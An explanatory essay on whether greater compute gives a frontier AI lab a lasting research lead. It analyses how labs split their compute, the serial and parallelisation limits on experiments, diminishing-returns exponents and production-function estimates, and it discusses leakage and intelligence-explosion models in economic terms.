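# Diminishing returns and leakage as limits on the research advantage that compute gives an AI lab

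## What research advantage is more compute supposed to give?

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence. Companies measure it in arithmetic operations (FLOPs), in chips, or in the electric power the chips draw. Frontier labs, the companies whose models are among the most capable of the day, have very unequal amounts of it. A lab with more compute can train larger models and serve more customers. Some of the industry's leading figures believe it can also do research faster, because it can run more experiments and find better methods sooner, and so pull further ahead of labs with less.

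Such research produces algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in methods and data that let the same compute produce a more capable model. This progress consists of many separate insights, which might include a way for a model to process long texts with less compute or a better mix of training material. Unlike a chip, an insight can be used by any number of labs at once, provided they have learned it.

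### Where a lab's compute goes

A lab uses its compute for inference, final training runs, and research. Inference means running finished models to answer customers' requests. Each final training run produces a model for release. Research compute is the compute a lab uses before a final run to try out ideas at various scales, generate artificial training data, and train models that nobody outside the lab sees.

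Final training runs made up less than a quarter of R&D compute spending at the three companies for which Denain and Wu (2026) had figures, though outsiders tend to picture the final run as the main expense of developing a model. Their paper, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compares each company's total spending on R&D compute, including research and final runs, with the estimated cost of training the models it released. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the total at OpenAI, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. The share was low despite large differences in the companies' size. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million, each over a one-year period.

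The estimates are rough. For OpenAI's total, the research institute Epoch AI relied on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, when the figures for the last quarter were still projections. Those reports also put serving costs at $1.8 billion, which would make research roughly two-thirds of OpenAI's compute bill for the year, serving about a quarter and final runs about 7%. Denain and Wu measured spending rather than computing operations, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the computing than of the bill.

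In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, a 2026 interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gave a rougher split for the leading labs: about 50% for research, 10% for development (the final runs) and 40% for serving. This is an analyst's estimate, not a disclosure by the labs. Patel said the final run is so small because engineers find it hard to make chips at many sites work together on one run, which leaves the rest of the fleet free for other work. By his account, pre-training Anthropic's Mythos model (the first long stage of its training) drew under 200 megawatts for about two months, when the company had far more.

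Anthropic's IPO prospectus, public since October 2026, allows a partial check. Tom's Hardware used it in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* to estimate that at most 27% of the $8.9 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% to training, research and the company's own use of its models. A year earlier the serving share was as high as 44%. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between R&D and serving, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The serving share therefore varies considerably, and Patel's 40% looks too high for Anthropic in 2026. The final training run's share is small in all the estimates that isolate it.

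### A bigger model and a better method

Compute gives a lab two different advantages, and people often run them together. A common shorthand multiplies them:

E = A × C

The "effective compute" behind a model, E, is the number of operations in the final training run, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the lab's methods, A. A lab can raise C tenfold without discovering anything, by putting ten times the operations into its final run. If its researchers also find methods that reach the same result with a third of the operations, A triples and E becomes thirty times what it was, but only the gain in A is a research advantage.

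C and A also behave differently over time. A lab can buy C directly, so a follower (a lab behind the leader) can close the gap in C by acquiring the same chips. A lab builds up A over years of experiments and keeps it whatever chips it runs on, but a follower that learns the methods gains the same A without buying any chips.

This matters for reading the evidence. Suppose that the labs with the most compute release the best models. That alone does not show that compute speeds up research, because a larger C would have the same effect if every lab used identical methods. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, came close to saying that C is most of the story when he talked to Dwarkesh Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential* (the two Patels are not related). He repeated a view that he has held since 2017: clever techniques matter little beside a short list of basic factors,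 and the first item on the list is raw compute. Taken at face value, that is a reason to expect the lab with the most compute to lead, and at the same time a reason to doubt that its research advantage adds much. (The list also includes the quality of the data, which is partly a matter of research, so the view does not reduce everything to C.)

### How the lead is supposed to compound

The argument for a widening lead rests on a feedback loop. More compute lets a lab run more experiments, which yield better methods and, in turn, better models. Better models earn more revenue, which pays for more compute.

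The first two links rest on the cost of testing ideas. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to try it at several sizes, and the larger trials are expensive. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google, which both had a lot of compute, developed modern language models, the "scaling laws" that relate a model's performance to its size and training, and the reasoning models that work through a problem at length before answering. This suggests that compute helps research, but the essay acknowledges that the discoveries may not have required much of it. Rich labs also pay more for talent, which could explain some of the apparent effect of compute. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power.

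Better methods make better models almost by the definition of A. Revenue figures support the next step, that better models earn more. Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9–10 billion in 2025. According to Dylan Patel, a megawatt of compute costs a lab about $10 million to $15 million, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from each megawatt it uses to serve customers. Anthropic can spend the difference on research and training, and can outbid companies that earn less from the same chips. Dylan Patel also expects the leading labs to use a shrinking share of their compute to serve customers, because they value a better future model more than current sales. The fall in Anthropic's serving share since 2025 fits that expectation.

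Revenue does not rise automatically, though. Anthropic took in $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that revenue grew much more slowly in the third quarter, to $17 billion, and that the company returned to operating losses. By November 2026, Anthropic had committed $900.9 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

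Investors are covering part of the difference. Anthropic expected to raise about $84.6 billion from its share sale and a private placement. A lab can thus buy compute before it has earned the money, but so can its competitors. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, quoted in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that it competes for compute with far wealthier technology companies, many of which build their own AI models and some of which design their own chips. A follower with a rich parent company does not need its own revenue to buy compute.

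This kind of feedback loop makes every lab in it grow, which doesn't by itself widen the leader's lead. If the leader and the follower both triple their compute each year, the ratio between them stays the same. The lead widens only if each cycle makes the leader grow by a larger proportion than the follower. That depends on how much additional compute improves research and how much of the result the leader can keep to itself.

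Several people have argued that a lead in AI could reinforce itself. In the January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable advantage because AI systems can eventually help make smarter AI systems. He was writing about the United States and its allies competing with China, not about competition between companies. The idea has since become part of Anthropic's business plan. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) takes "closing the loop", the use of AI to improve AI, to be the core of that plan. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. In this version of the argument, a better model speeds up research directly, rather than by bringing in revenue to fund it.

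### How unequal the labs are

At the end of 2025 the largest American labs were within a factor of three of one another. Epoch AI's estimates count compute in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as a common yardstick:

| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
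| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals overlap so much that the first two could easily be in the reverse order. Growth is clearest at OpenAI, which has disclosed that its capacity was 0.2 gigawatts of electric power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025.

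The gap with the Chinese labs is much larger. Dylan Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and put the leading Chinese labs at 100 to 200 megawatts at most, except for TikTok's owner ByteDance, which he put well above that. Those figures give a ratio of 25 to 50, which may be somewhat too high because it compares a forecast for December with what the Chinese labs had when he spoke. Spending also shows a large gap, since Anthropic paid over ten times as much for compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, by Epoch AI's count. Anthropic's prospectus lists contracts in dollars and gives no capacity in gigawatts, so it cannot be used to confirm Patel's figure for the company.

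Patel also predicted that OpenAI and Anthropic would control most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028. He put their combined share of new capacity at about 30% in 2026 and 40% to 50% in 2027. He then measured compute in operations rather than watts. New chips do three to five times as much work per watt as the previous generation, so whoever takes the newest capacity has a larger share of the world's compute than of the electricity that powers it.

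Patel estimated that the world would add about 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, bringing the total to somewhat above 200. If the two labs took half of the 2028 additions, they would end that year with about a third of the world's gigawatts. Better chips would raise their share of operations, but not above half, because they would not have taken more than half of the new capacity in any year. To reach a majority, they would need a larger share of the 2028 additions. Patel discussed a share of 70% to 80% but thought it would be difficult to get. The labs would have to pay perhaps $25 million to $50 million per megawatt, which they could afford only if they were free to sell their best models. Epoch AI's list of its publications, *Our latest work*, includes a May 2026 entry titled "Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)".

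### Two limits on the advantage

Extra compute may speed up research less than proportionally. In a simple model, research speed is proportional to Rᵝ, where R is research compute and β is the compute exponent. If β is 1, doubling compute doubles the speed, but if β is 0.5, a lab with 25 times its rival's compute works only five times as fast. One reason to expect a low β is that many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The number of such steps in a line of research is its serial depth. Another reason is that research also needs people to think of experiments and interpret them. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily chips can replace researchers, and when it is below 1, the scarcer input limits progress. Even multiplying every input at once, including people, may bring less than a proportional gain, and a separate exponent, the parallelisation penalty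 λ, expresses that loss.

The second limit is leakage, which occurs when a leader's insights or capabilities reach followers that did not do all the work of discovering them. Researchers change employers, published papers and products give clues, and a follower can train its own model on the outputs of the leader's, which is called distillation. Leakage could matter a great deal because of how compute is divided. Denain and Wu point out that if most of the spending goes on finding out what works, a competitor that learns the answer can reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost, though it still needs time and chips for its own final run. A follower's lag is the time it takes to reach a level of capability after the leader has reached it. A research advantage that leaks quickly may show up as a lag of some months that never grows.

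## Why can't a lab run all its experiments at once?

Even with vast amounts of compute, a lab could not build every possible model and keep the best one. The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers a model with 10 trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, and light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that stored them all.

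A lab has to choose its experiments, and it chooses better once it has seen earlier results. Extra chips speed up research only as far as the lab can split the work into different useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results.

### Steps that have to wait

Training happens in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of examples, the software works out how to adjust the parameters, and the next step starts from the adjusted parameters, so the steps can't run at the same time. A lab can use more chips to process a bigger batch, but past a certain size a bigger batch hardly improves the adjustment. If a lab had to see the result of one two-month run, like the pre-training of Mythos, before designing the next, it could do only six a year, however many chips it owned.

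Computer engineers use a formula for this, Amdahl's law. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and n processors split the rest evenly, the job speeds up by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

In an example of Amdahl's law from *Digital Transformation of Enterprise Architecture* (Kale, 2019), 100 processors make a program about 50 times as fast, rather than 100, when 1% of its work must be done in sequence. Even unlimited processors would make it only 100 times as fast. By the same law, if a tenth of a research project's time goes on steps that must wait for one another, no amount of compute can make the project more than ten times as fast.

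A second chain runs from one experiment to the next. One example is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight H100 chips. Each record builds on the program that set the last one, and contestants have cut the time from 45 minutes to under three since June 2024. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the records by how deep the new idea was and where it came from. Record 18 lowered a "softcap", a limit on how extreme the model's scores for the next word can get, from 30 to 15. Nobody could have tried that until someone had put a softcap into the program. Record 7, an upgrade to a newer version of the PyTorch software, didn't depend on any earlier record in this way.

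Automated searches also work in rounds. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a program turned ideas from language models into code and tested them in large parallel experiments. One version of the search used the results to decide what to try next. It found a method for post-training, the stage that refines a model after pre-training, that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard method. The search both ran many experiments at once and used earlier results, so we can't tell from the scores how much each contributed.

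Researchers at the labs describe waiting for experiments as a constraint. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), interviewers asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each of their colleagues and worked 30 times as fast. Most of the five said the running time of experiments would then be the main limit on progress. This is thin evidence, since the interviewers found all five through their own contacts. The answers also mix two problems. One researcher complained of a backlog of experiments, which more chips would clear, but more chips do much less to shorten the wait for an experiment that is already running.

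*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), a paper on when a crash programme could build human-level AI, makes a similar argument about money. Large sums help most when researchers can try several approaches at once and get quick feedback on each. If researchers have to solve the problems in a fixed order, or one of the problems inherently takes a long time, extra money does little to speed up the work.

### The hundredth experiment is worth less than the first

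Even if no experiment has to wait for another, running a hundred at once may produce much less than a hundred times the progress, partly because some will lead to the same discovery. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated that each further 1% improvement in the NanoGPT speedrun costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. If two contestants independently find the same 1% improvement, they spend about $5,000 between them to improve the record by 1%. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper about research on chips, warns of the same waste when teams rediscover an innovation in parallel. How often this happens inside frontier labs isn't public.

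Some repetition is useful. Training involves chance, so a 1% gain in a single run may be luck. Careful researchers repeat the run with different random starting points before they rely on the result, but these repeat runs also use compute without testing a new idea.

Labs also try their most promising ideas first. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, describe the early stage of innovation as a prioritised search. There are far too many combinations to test, so scientists predict which will work and start with those. A lab does the same when it chooses among changes to its optimizer (the rule for adjusting parameters), its architecture and its training data. If it has enough compute for ten experiments, it runs the ten its researchers think most likely to work. If its compute then doubles, it adds the next ten, which they thought less likely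 to work. The backlog in the Forethought interviews shows that a lab has more ideas than it has the compute to test, but the waiting ideas are probably worse on average than the ones already running.

How steeply returns fall depends on how well researchers can predict which experiments will work. If they had no idea, the hundredth experiment would be as likely to succeed as the first. The researchers whom Forethought interviewed disagreed about how well people can choose. One thought many people are already excellent at it, within a limit set by noise in the results, while others expected large gains from choosing better. The speedrun records also don't run neatly from the best ideas to the worst. METR counts both the Muon optimizer, which was record 3, and a new attention method, which was record 58, as inventions of the contest. Some of the records between them needed little more than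 a software upgrade or a changed setting.

Somebody then has to read the results, compare them and combine them. Two changes that each help on their own may interfere with each other. A new optimizer, for instance, may work best with different settings, so the lab has to retest an architecture that looked good under the old one. Ten successful changes form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950, far too many to test one by one. One of Forethought's interviewees doubted that the number of projects would grow in proportion to the number of researchers, because the work may be hard to divide and colleagues have to review one another's code. Another thought that poor communication does companies a lot of harm, with executives acting as bottlenecks for information, but guessed that most progress comes from exceptional experiments that go ahead anyway. If so, poor coordination wastes many of a lab's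 experiments but doesn't slow its progress much.

### The whole fleet can't work on one job

Current engineering doesn't let a lab put all its chips on one large experiment to finish it sooner, which might otherwise get around these problems. Mythos drew about 200 megawatts at its peak, something like a tenth of Anthropic's fleet. Patel put the company's total at under 2 gigawatts at the start of 2026, though later in the same interview he spoke of "multiple gigawatts" when describing Mythos's training.

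Among the difficulties he listed are linking chips at many sites and putting that many chips in one place. Reinforcement learning, the stage after pre-training in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, drew even less power at any single site. Having the model attempt more tasks in parallel doesn't necessarily improve it. The lab also had to finish pre-training before it could start reinforcement learning.

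Engineers may loosen this limit, and Patel expects the line between research and training to blur as AI systems take over more of the coding. For now, the limit means a lab with ten times the compute can't finish its largest run ten times sooner. The lab uses much of its extra compute to run more experiments in parallel, so the value of that compute depends heavily on how useful those experiments are.

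### Breadth and speed: an illustration

A simple example with made-up numbers can show what is at stake. Each round of experiments takes two weeks. Each candidate improvement brings a gain that is an independent random draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1%, which means that small gains are common and large ones increasingly rare. If the lab can keep only the best candidate from each round, because the candidates are rival ways of doing the same thing, its expected gain from n candidates is

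1% × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

The sum in brackets is a harmonic number, so the second candidate adds half a percentage point to the expected gain, the tenth a tenth of a point and the hundredth a hundredth of a point. At the other extreme, all the candidates improve different parts of the model and their gains add up. A lab might also be in between, able to combine at most ten improvements per round.

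| Candidates per round | Keep only the best | Combine the best ten | Combine all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 32.6% | 100% |

Going from ten candidates to a hundred takes ten times the compute. It multiplies the gain by 1.8 if only one candidate survives, by 3.3 if ten do and by ten if all do. The middle result is close to what a compute exponent β of 0.5 would give, since the square root of ten is about 3.2. So β can depend on how well a lab's improvements fit together, and it can change as the lab grows. When only the best candidate survives, each doubling of compute adds about the same number of percentage points, which is a shrinking proportion of what the lab already has.

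Suppose instead that experiments run ten times as fast, so the lab gets 260 rounds a year rather than 26. If it tests ten candidates per round and keeps only the best, its gains add up to 762% over the year, without compounding. A lab that tests a hundred candidates in each of 26 slower rounds also runs 2,600 experiments but gains only 135%. Speed helps more than breadth because the lab keeps a winner from every round and builds on it in the next. This advantage disappears if all the gains can be combined, since the order and grouping of the experiments then make no difference.

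A lab with more compute can speed up each experiment somewhat by running it on more chips, until a larger batch is no longer useful or the chips can't exchange data quickly enough. It can also buy faster chips or design experiments that give an answer sooner, but so can a follower with less compute.

These results depend on the example's assumptions. If half of the hundred candidates duplicate the other half, the lab that keeps only the best loses little (it gains 4.5% instead of 5.2%), while the lab that can combine everything loses half its gain. Duplication therefore does the most harm where breadth would otherwise help most. One researcher told Forethought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, which would make very large gains much more common than in the exponential case. If a gain twice as large is only four times as rare, the expected best of n candidates grows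 roughly with the square root of n. Ten times the compute then yields roughly three times the gain, even if the lab keeps only the best candidate. The example also assumes that the supply of ideas never gets worse, which overstates the benefit of both breadth and speed.

The speedrun contest shows that many real improvements combine. Training became fifteen times as fast over at least 58 records on METR's list, most of which had to work together with earlier improvements. But the contestants found these improvements in sequence, so the total doesn't show how many they could have found in a single round.

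### A ceiling on what research can absorb

All the returns in this example diminish, except where every gain can be combined, but none of them stops. More compute always brings more progress. Economists usually make the same assumption about research in general. In the standard model, which goes back to the economist Charles Jones, the speed of progress is

k × S^λ

where S is the research input, λ is the parallelisation penalty, and k falls over time as ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of S brings the same proportional gain, no matter how large S already is, and so a big enough input can produce any speed at all.

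Trammell finds it implausible that a lab could run all its experiments at once. His example is a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to identify the improvements, carry them out and test them, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would help, because the engineers could then run many tests at once. He uses the term "parallelization technology" for anything that lets people or machines divide research, carry it out in parallel, coordinate it and combine the results. His example from AI is Anthropic's software for teams of agents, which lets one project use more compute productively. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, would also qualify, because it processes all the words of a training text at once, while the recurrent networks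 before it had to process them one after another.

In his model, effective research input is the smaller of two quantities: the raw input S, and the amount P that parallelization technology can absorb. The speed of progress becomes

k × min(S, P)^λ

While S is below P, this gives the same answer as the standard model. Above P, adding researchers and compute has no effect until the technology improves, and improving it is a research problem with the same limits.

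A limit on how much research input a lab can absorb also limits a leader's advantage over its competitors, although Trammell was writing about something else. Suppose the leader has 300 units of research input, the follower has 100, and both can absorb at most 150. With λ at 1, the leader works 1.5 times as fast as the follower, not three times as fast. If both could absorb only 100, the leader's extra compute would bring no research advantage. To benefit fully from its compute, the leader would also need better ways of organising research than the follower has, and would have to keep them to itself.

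There is little reason to think that the frontier labs have reached such a ceiling. Trammell believes that parallelization technology has generally improved fast enough in the past, and that a shortage of research inputs has been the more common limit. His argument is about what could happen if inputs suddenly grew very quickly. If the ceiling didn't limit research in the past, data from that period can't show where it is.

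### Trammell's three cases

Trammell asked whether AI systems that did all AI research would improve themselves at an ever-increasing pace. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would find still better algorithms. In the standard model, this feedback makes progress accelerate if the number of researchers grows fast enough to outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In Trammell's model, the ability to put those researchers to use also has to grow.

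In an invented example, each doubling of algorithm quality doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run and makes the next doubling require 1.5 times as much effective research. The first doubling takes a year, and speed is proportional to effective research (λ = 1).

- If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research inputs, the standard result holds. The lab can use all of its new researchers, so each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and the whole endless series would fit into four years. No real process could do that, but the arithmetic shows what an explosion means in these models.
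- If parallelization technology improves more slowly than research inputs but still faster than the frontier of technology, there is an explosion at a slower pace. Suppose that the amount of research the lab can absorb grows 1.8 times with each doubling of quality. Each doubling then takes five-sixths as long as the last, and the series takes six years.
- If parallelization technology improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising. In the example, absorption grows 1.5 times per doubling, which only matches the growing difficulty, and every doubling takes a year.

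These cases change what forecasters can conclude from comparing how fast algorithms improved with how fast research inputs grew. If algorithms improved more slowly than inputs grew, neither model predicts an explosion. If they improved faster, the standard model predicts one, but in Trammell's model the outcome also depends on how quickly parallelization technology responds to investment, which hardly anyone has studied.

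### How others have responded

Before Trammell, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Its model is one of those that leave out a ceiling on parallel work. The power law has remained in use since his essay. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), published in October, keeps it but includes a different ceiling, one that comes from human labour. If AI can do a share α of research tasks and people must do the rest, then even unlimited compute can't raise research capacity above

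L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is the amount of human labour and σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1. With σ at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, the maximum is 100 times what the people could do alone. This ceiling rises without limit as the last tasks are automated. Trammell's would still be there when no human work was left, since AI researchers also have to wait for results and avoid repeating one another's work.

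An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, similarly warns that the Jones model may describe research well within the observed range but mislead far outside it, because real research runs into shortages of compute and limits on parallel work.

One early reply to Trammell accepted his model but predicted that future AI systems would remove most of the coordination problem. If they could share memories and detailed internal states directly, they would rarely duplicate a plan or lose track of a result, and the main remaining limit would be the number of experiments that have to run one after another. Trammell partly agrees. Copies of a model start with identical knowledge and can share code and logs without years of training, so he expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together. But he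 notes that copies of today's models tend to make the same mistakes, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

A lab with a lot of compute for running AI researchers could run fewer of them at a higher speed instead of more of them in parallel. The worse the returns to parallel work, the more the lab gains by doing this. The higher speed would shorten the time spent on thinking and coding but not a two-month training run, so experiments would account for a larger share of the total delay.

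Trammell proposes to measure the ceiling directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, and recording how far they get in a fixed time. Fixing the time separates the losses caused by parallel work from the effect of ideas getting harder to find over the years. Researchers could then see at what group size the agents begin to repeat one another's work, and whether better coordination tools change that size.

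The biggest public experiment of roughly this kind was designed to compare models as researchers. For *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect ran 153 autonomous attempts at an optimizer-only version of the speedrun, using 18 different models and giving each attempt eight H200 chips and up to eight days. Finding Trammell's ceiling would instead require comparing groups of different sizes whose members could learn from one another.

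His research paper on the model also suggests a test that takes fewer resources, which is to check which improvements in the speedrun's history depended on earlier ones. If most were independent, like the PyTorch upgrade, a lab with enough compute could have found them at the same time, but if most built on earlier ones, like the lowered softcap, it would have had to wait for them however many chips it owned.

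## How much faster does research go with more compute?

Tests like Trammell's would measure one part of a wider relationship, between everything a lab puts into research and the speed at which its algorithms improve. Economists describe such relationships with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the one for AI research as

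dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

The left side is the speed of algorithmic progress, where A is the quality of a lab's algorithms. On the right, K is research compute, L is the labour of researchers, and F combines the two into research effort. The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress, and θ is a constant for everything else that affects a lab's productivity.

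F has constant returns to scale, so twice the compute and twice the staff make twice the research effort. Any loss from doing too much at once goes into λ instead. The usual formula for F is

F(K, L) = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here γ is the weight of compute and ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, ρ is 0 and the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ), the Cobb–Douglas case. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative and the scarcer input limits progress. When σ is above 1, a lab can make up for a shortage of one input with more of the other.

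### Three kinds of diminishing returns

People who say AI research has diminishing returns may mean λ, φ or β, which have different consequences for a lab with a lot of compute.

λ applies when a lab multiplies all its inputs at once. If λ is 0.5, a lab that doubles both its chips and its staff works 1.4 times as fast. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

φ is about ideas getting harder to find over time. When it is below 1, the same research effort brings a smaller percentage improvement as the algorithms get better. With φ at 0.5, a lab whose algorithms have become four times as good improves them at half the percentage rate it managed before. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between the size of a model and the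 amount of data. Each could happen only once. (That paper uses the letter β for 1 − φ, which has nothing to do with the compute exponent.)

β, the compute exponent, applies when a lab adds chips and hires nobody. It doesn't appear in the equation but follows from it:

β = λ × s

where s is the percentage by which research effort rises when compute rises by 1%. It lies between 0 and 1, so β can't be larger than λ. In the Cobb–Douglas case s always equals γ, and β is a true constant. If σ is below 1, s shrinks as the lab adds chips without adding people, and each doubling of compute brings less than the one before.

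Suppose λ is 0.8 and s is 0.5, so β is 0.4. A lab with ten times its rival's compute and the same staff works 2.5 times as fast. If it also had ten times the staff, it would work 6.3 times as fast.

φ affects what becomes of such a lead. Take two labs that learn nothing from each other, one of which always puts in twice the research effort of the other. At first the bigger lab improves at a higher percentage rate. But it also reaches the harder ideas sooner, and if φ is below 1, its growth rate falls back towards its rival's. The ratio between the two labs' algorithms settles at

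(ratio of research effort)^(λ/(1 − φ))

With λ and φ both at 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the bigger lab's algorithms end up twice as good as the smaller lab's. That ratio then stops growing, even without leakage.

### What the historical record can show

Economists call the exponent λ/(1 − φ) the return to research. It is the easiest part of the equation to estimate. If algorithms have improved at a steady rate, it equals the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

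*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return to research effort at about 1. The estimate assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both tripled each year. The figure for research effort is based on staff at the frontier labs growing two- to threefold a year and the stock of chips growing about 3.3-fold. Both figures are shaky. One estimate listed in the paper has efficiency growing tenfold a year across all stages of model development, which would make the return 2.1.

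*Efficiency vs Capability* estimates a value of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The earlier estimates it collects have central values from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. Its own calculation counts only staff as the research input, but labs were also buying chips very quickly in those years, so some of the effect it attributes to extra researchers may have come from extra compute.

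Even if we knew this ratio exactly, we couldn't use it alone to work out the effect of a sudden increase in research effort. The ratio is 1 if λ is 1 and φ is 0, but also if both are 0.5. Ten times the research effort would immediately make a lab ten times as fast in the first case and 3.2 times as fast in the second. *Efficiency vs Capability* notes that its data can't separate the two exponents.

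Research on other industries mostly provides evidence about φ. Jones's 1995 model already had both exponents. Bloom and colleagues (2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors and, by Cunningham and colleagues' account, found that steady growth took ever more research effort. This is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't help much in predicting what would happen if one firm multiplied its laboratory equipment tenfold this year.

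### Ten times the compute, the same staff

To estimate the effect of compute alone from the effect of research effort, we need to know how well chips can substitute for researchers. The economic argument began with the opposite case, in which a lab has a fixed amount of compute and suddenly gains a huge workforce of AI researchers. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) examined the objection that such a lab would soon run short of compute for experiments. Researchers at Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Davidson calculated that with this value, even unlimited labour would make research at most about six times as fast.

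He gave compute and labour equal weight, so the same arithmetic applies to a lab that multiplies its compute and keeps its staff unchanged. With ρ at −0.4, ten times the compute gives a K^ρ of 10^−0.4, or 0.40, while L^ρ stays at 1. The average of the two is 0.70, and raising that to the power 1/ρ, or −2.5, gives 2.4 times the original research effort. If compute is unlimited, K^ρ falls to zero, the average is 0.5, and research effort reaches 5.7 times its original level.

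Here are the same calculations for other values of σ:

| σ (and ρ) | 3 times the compute | 10 times | 25 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (−1) | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.71 (−0.4) | 1.6 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 (−0.2) | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 32 |
| 1 (0) | 1.7 | 3.2 | 5.0 | no limit |
| 2.58 (0.61) | 1.9 | 4.6 | 10 | no limit |

These are multiples of research effort, and they equal multiples of research speed only if λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, an effort multiple of 2.4 becomes a speed multiple of 1.6.

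σ matters enormously in the last column and hardly at all in the first. The largest American labs are within a factor of three of one another in compute, and at that distance the answer is somewhere between 1.5 and 1.9 whichever σ is right. For the gap between OpenAI or Anthropic and most Chinese labs, which Patel's figures put at 25 or more, σ makes the difference between a lab that is twice as productive and one that is ten times as productive.

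The assumption of equal weights matters about as much. Davidson defends it by arguing that labs pay very high salaries and their researchers keep asking for more compute, so neither input can be nearly worthless at the margin. This rules out extreme weights but leaves a wide range. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and ρ is still −0.4, ten times the compute gives 3.6 times the research effort, and the ceiling is 15.6 times. If compute has a weight of a quarter, ten times the compute gives 1.5 times the research effort, and the ceiling is 2.1 times.

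### Is AI research like manufacturing?

Davidson thinks ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, and he doesn't believe the figure from manufacturing. He reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15.

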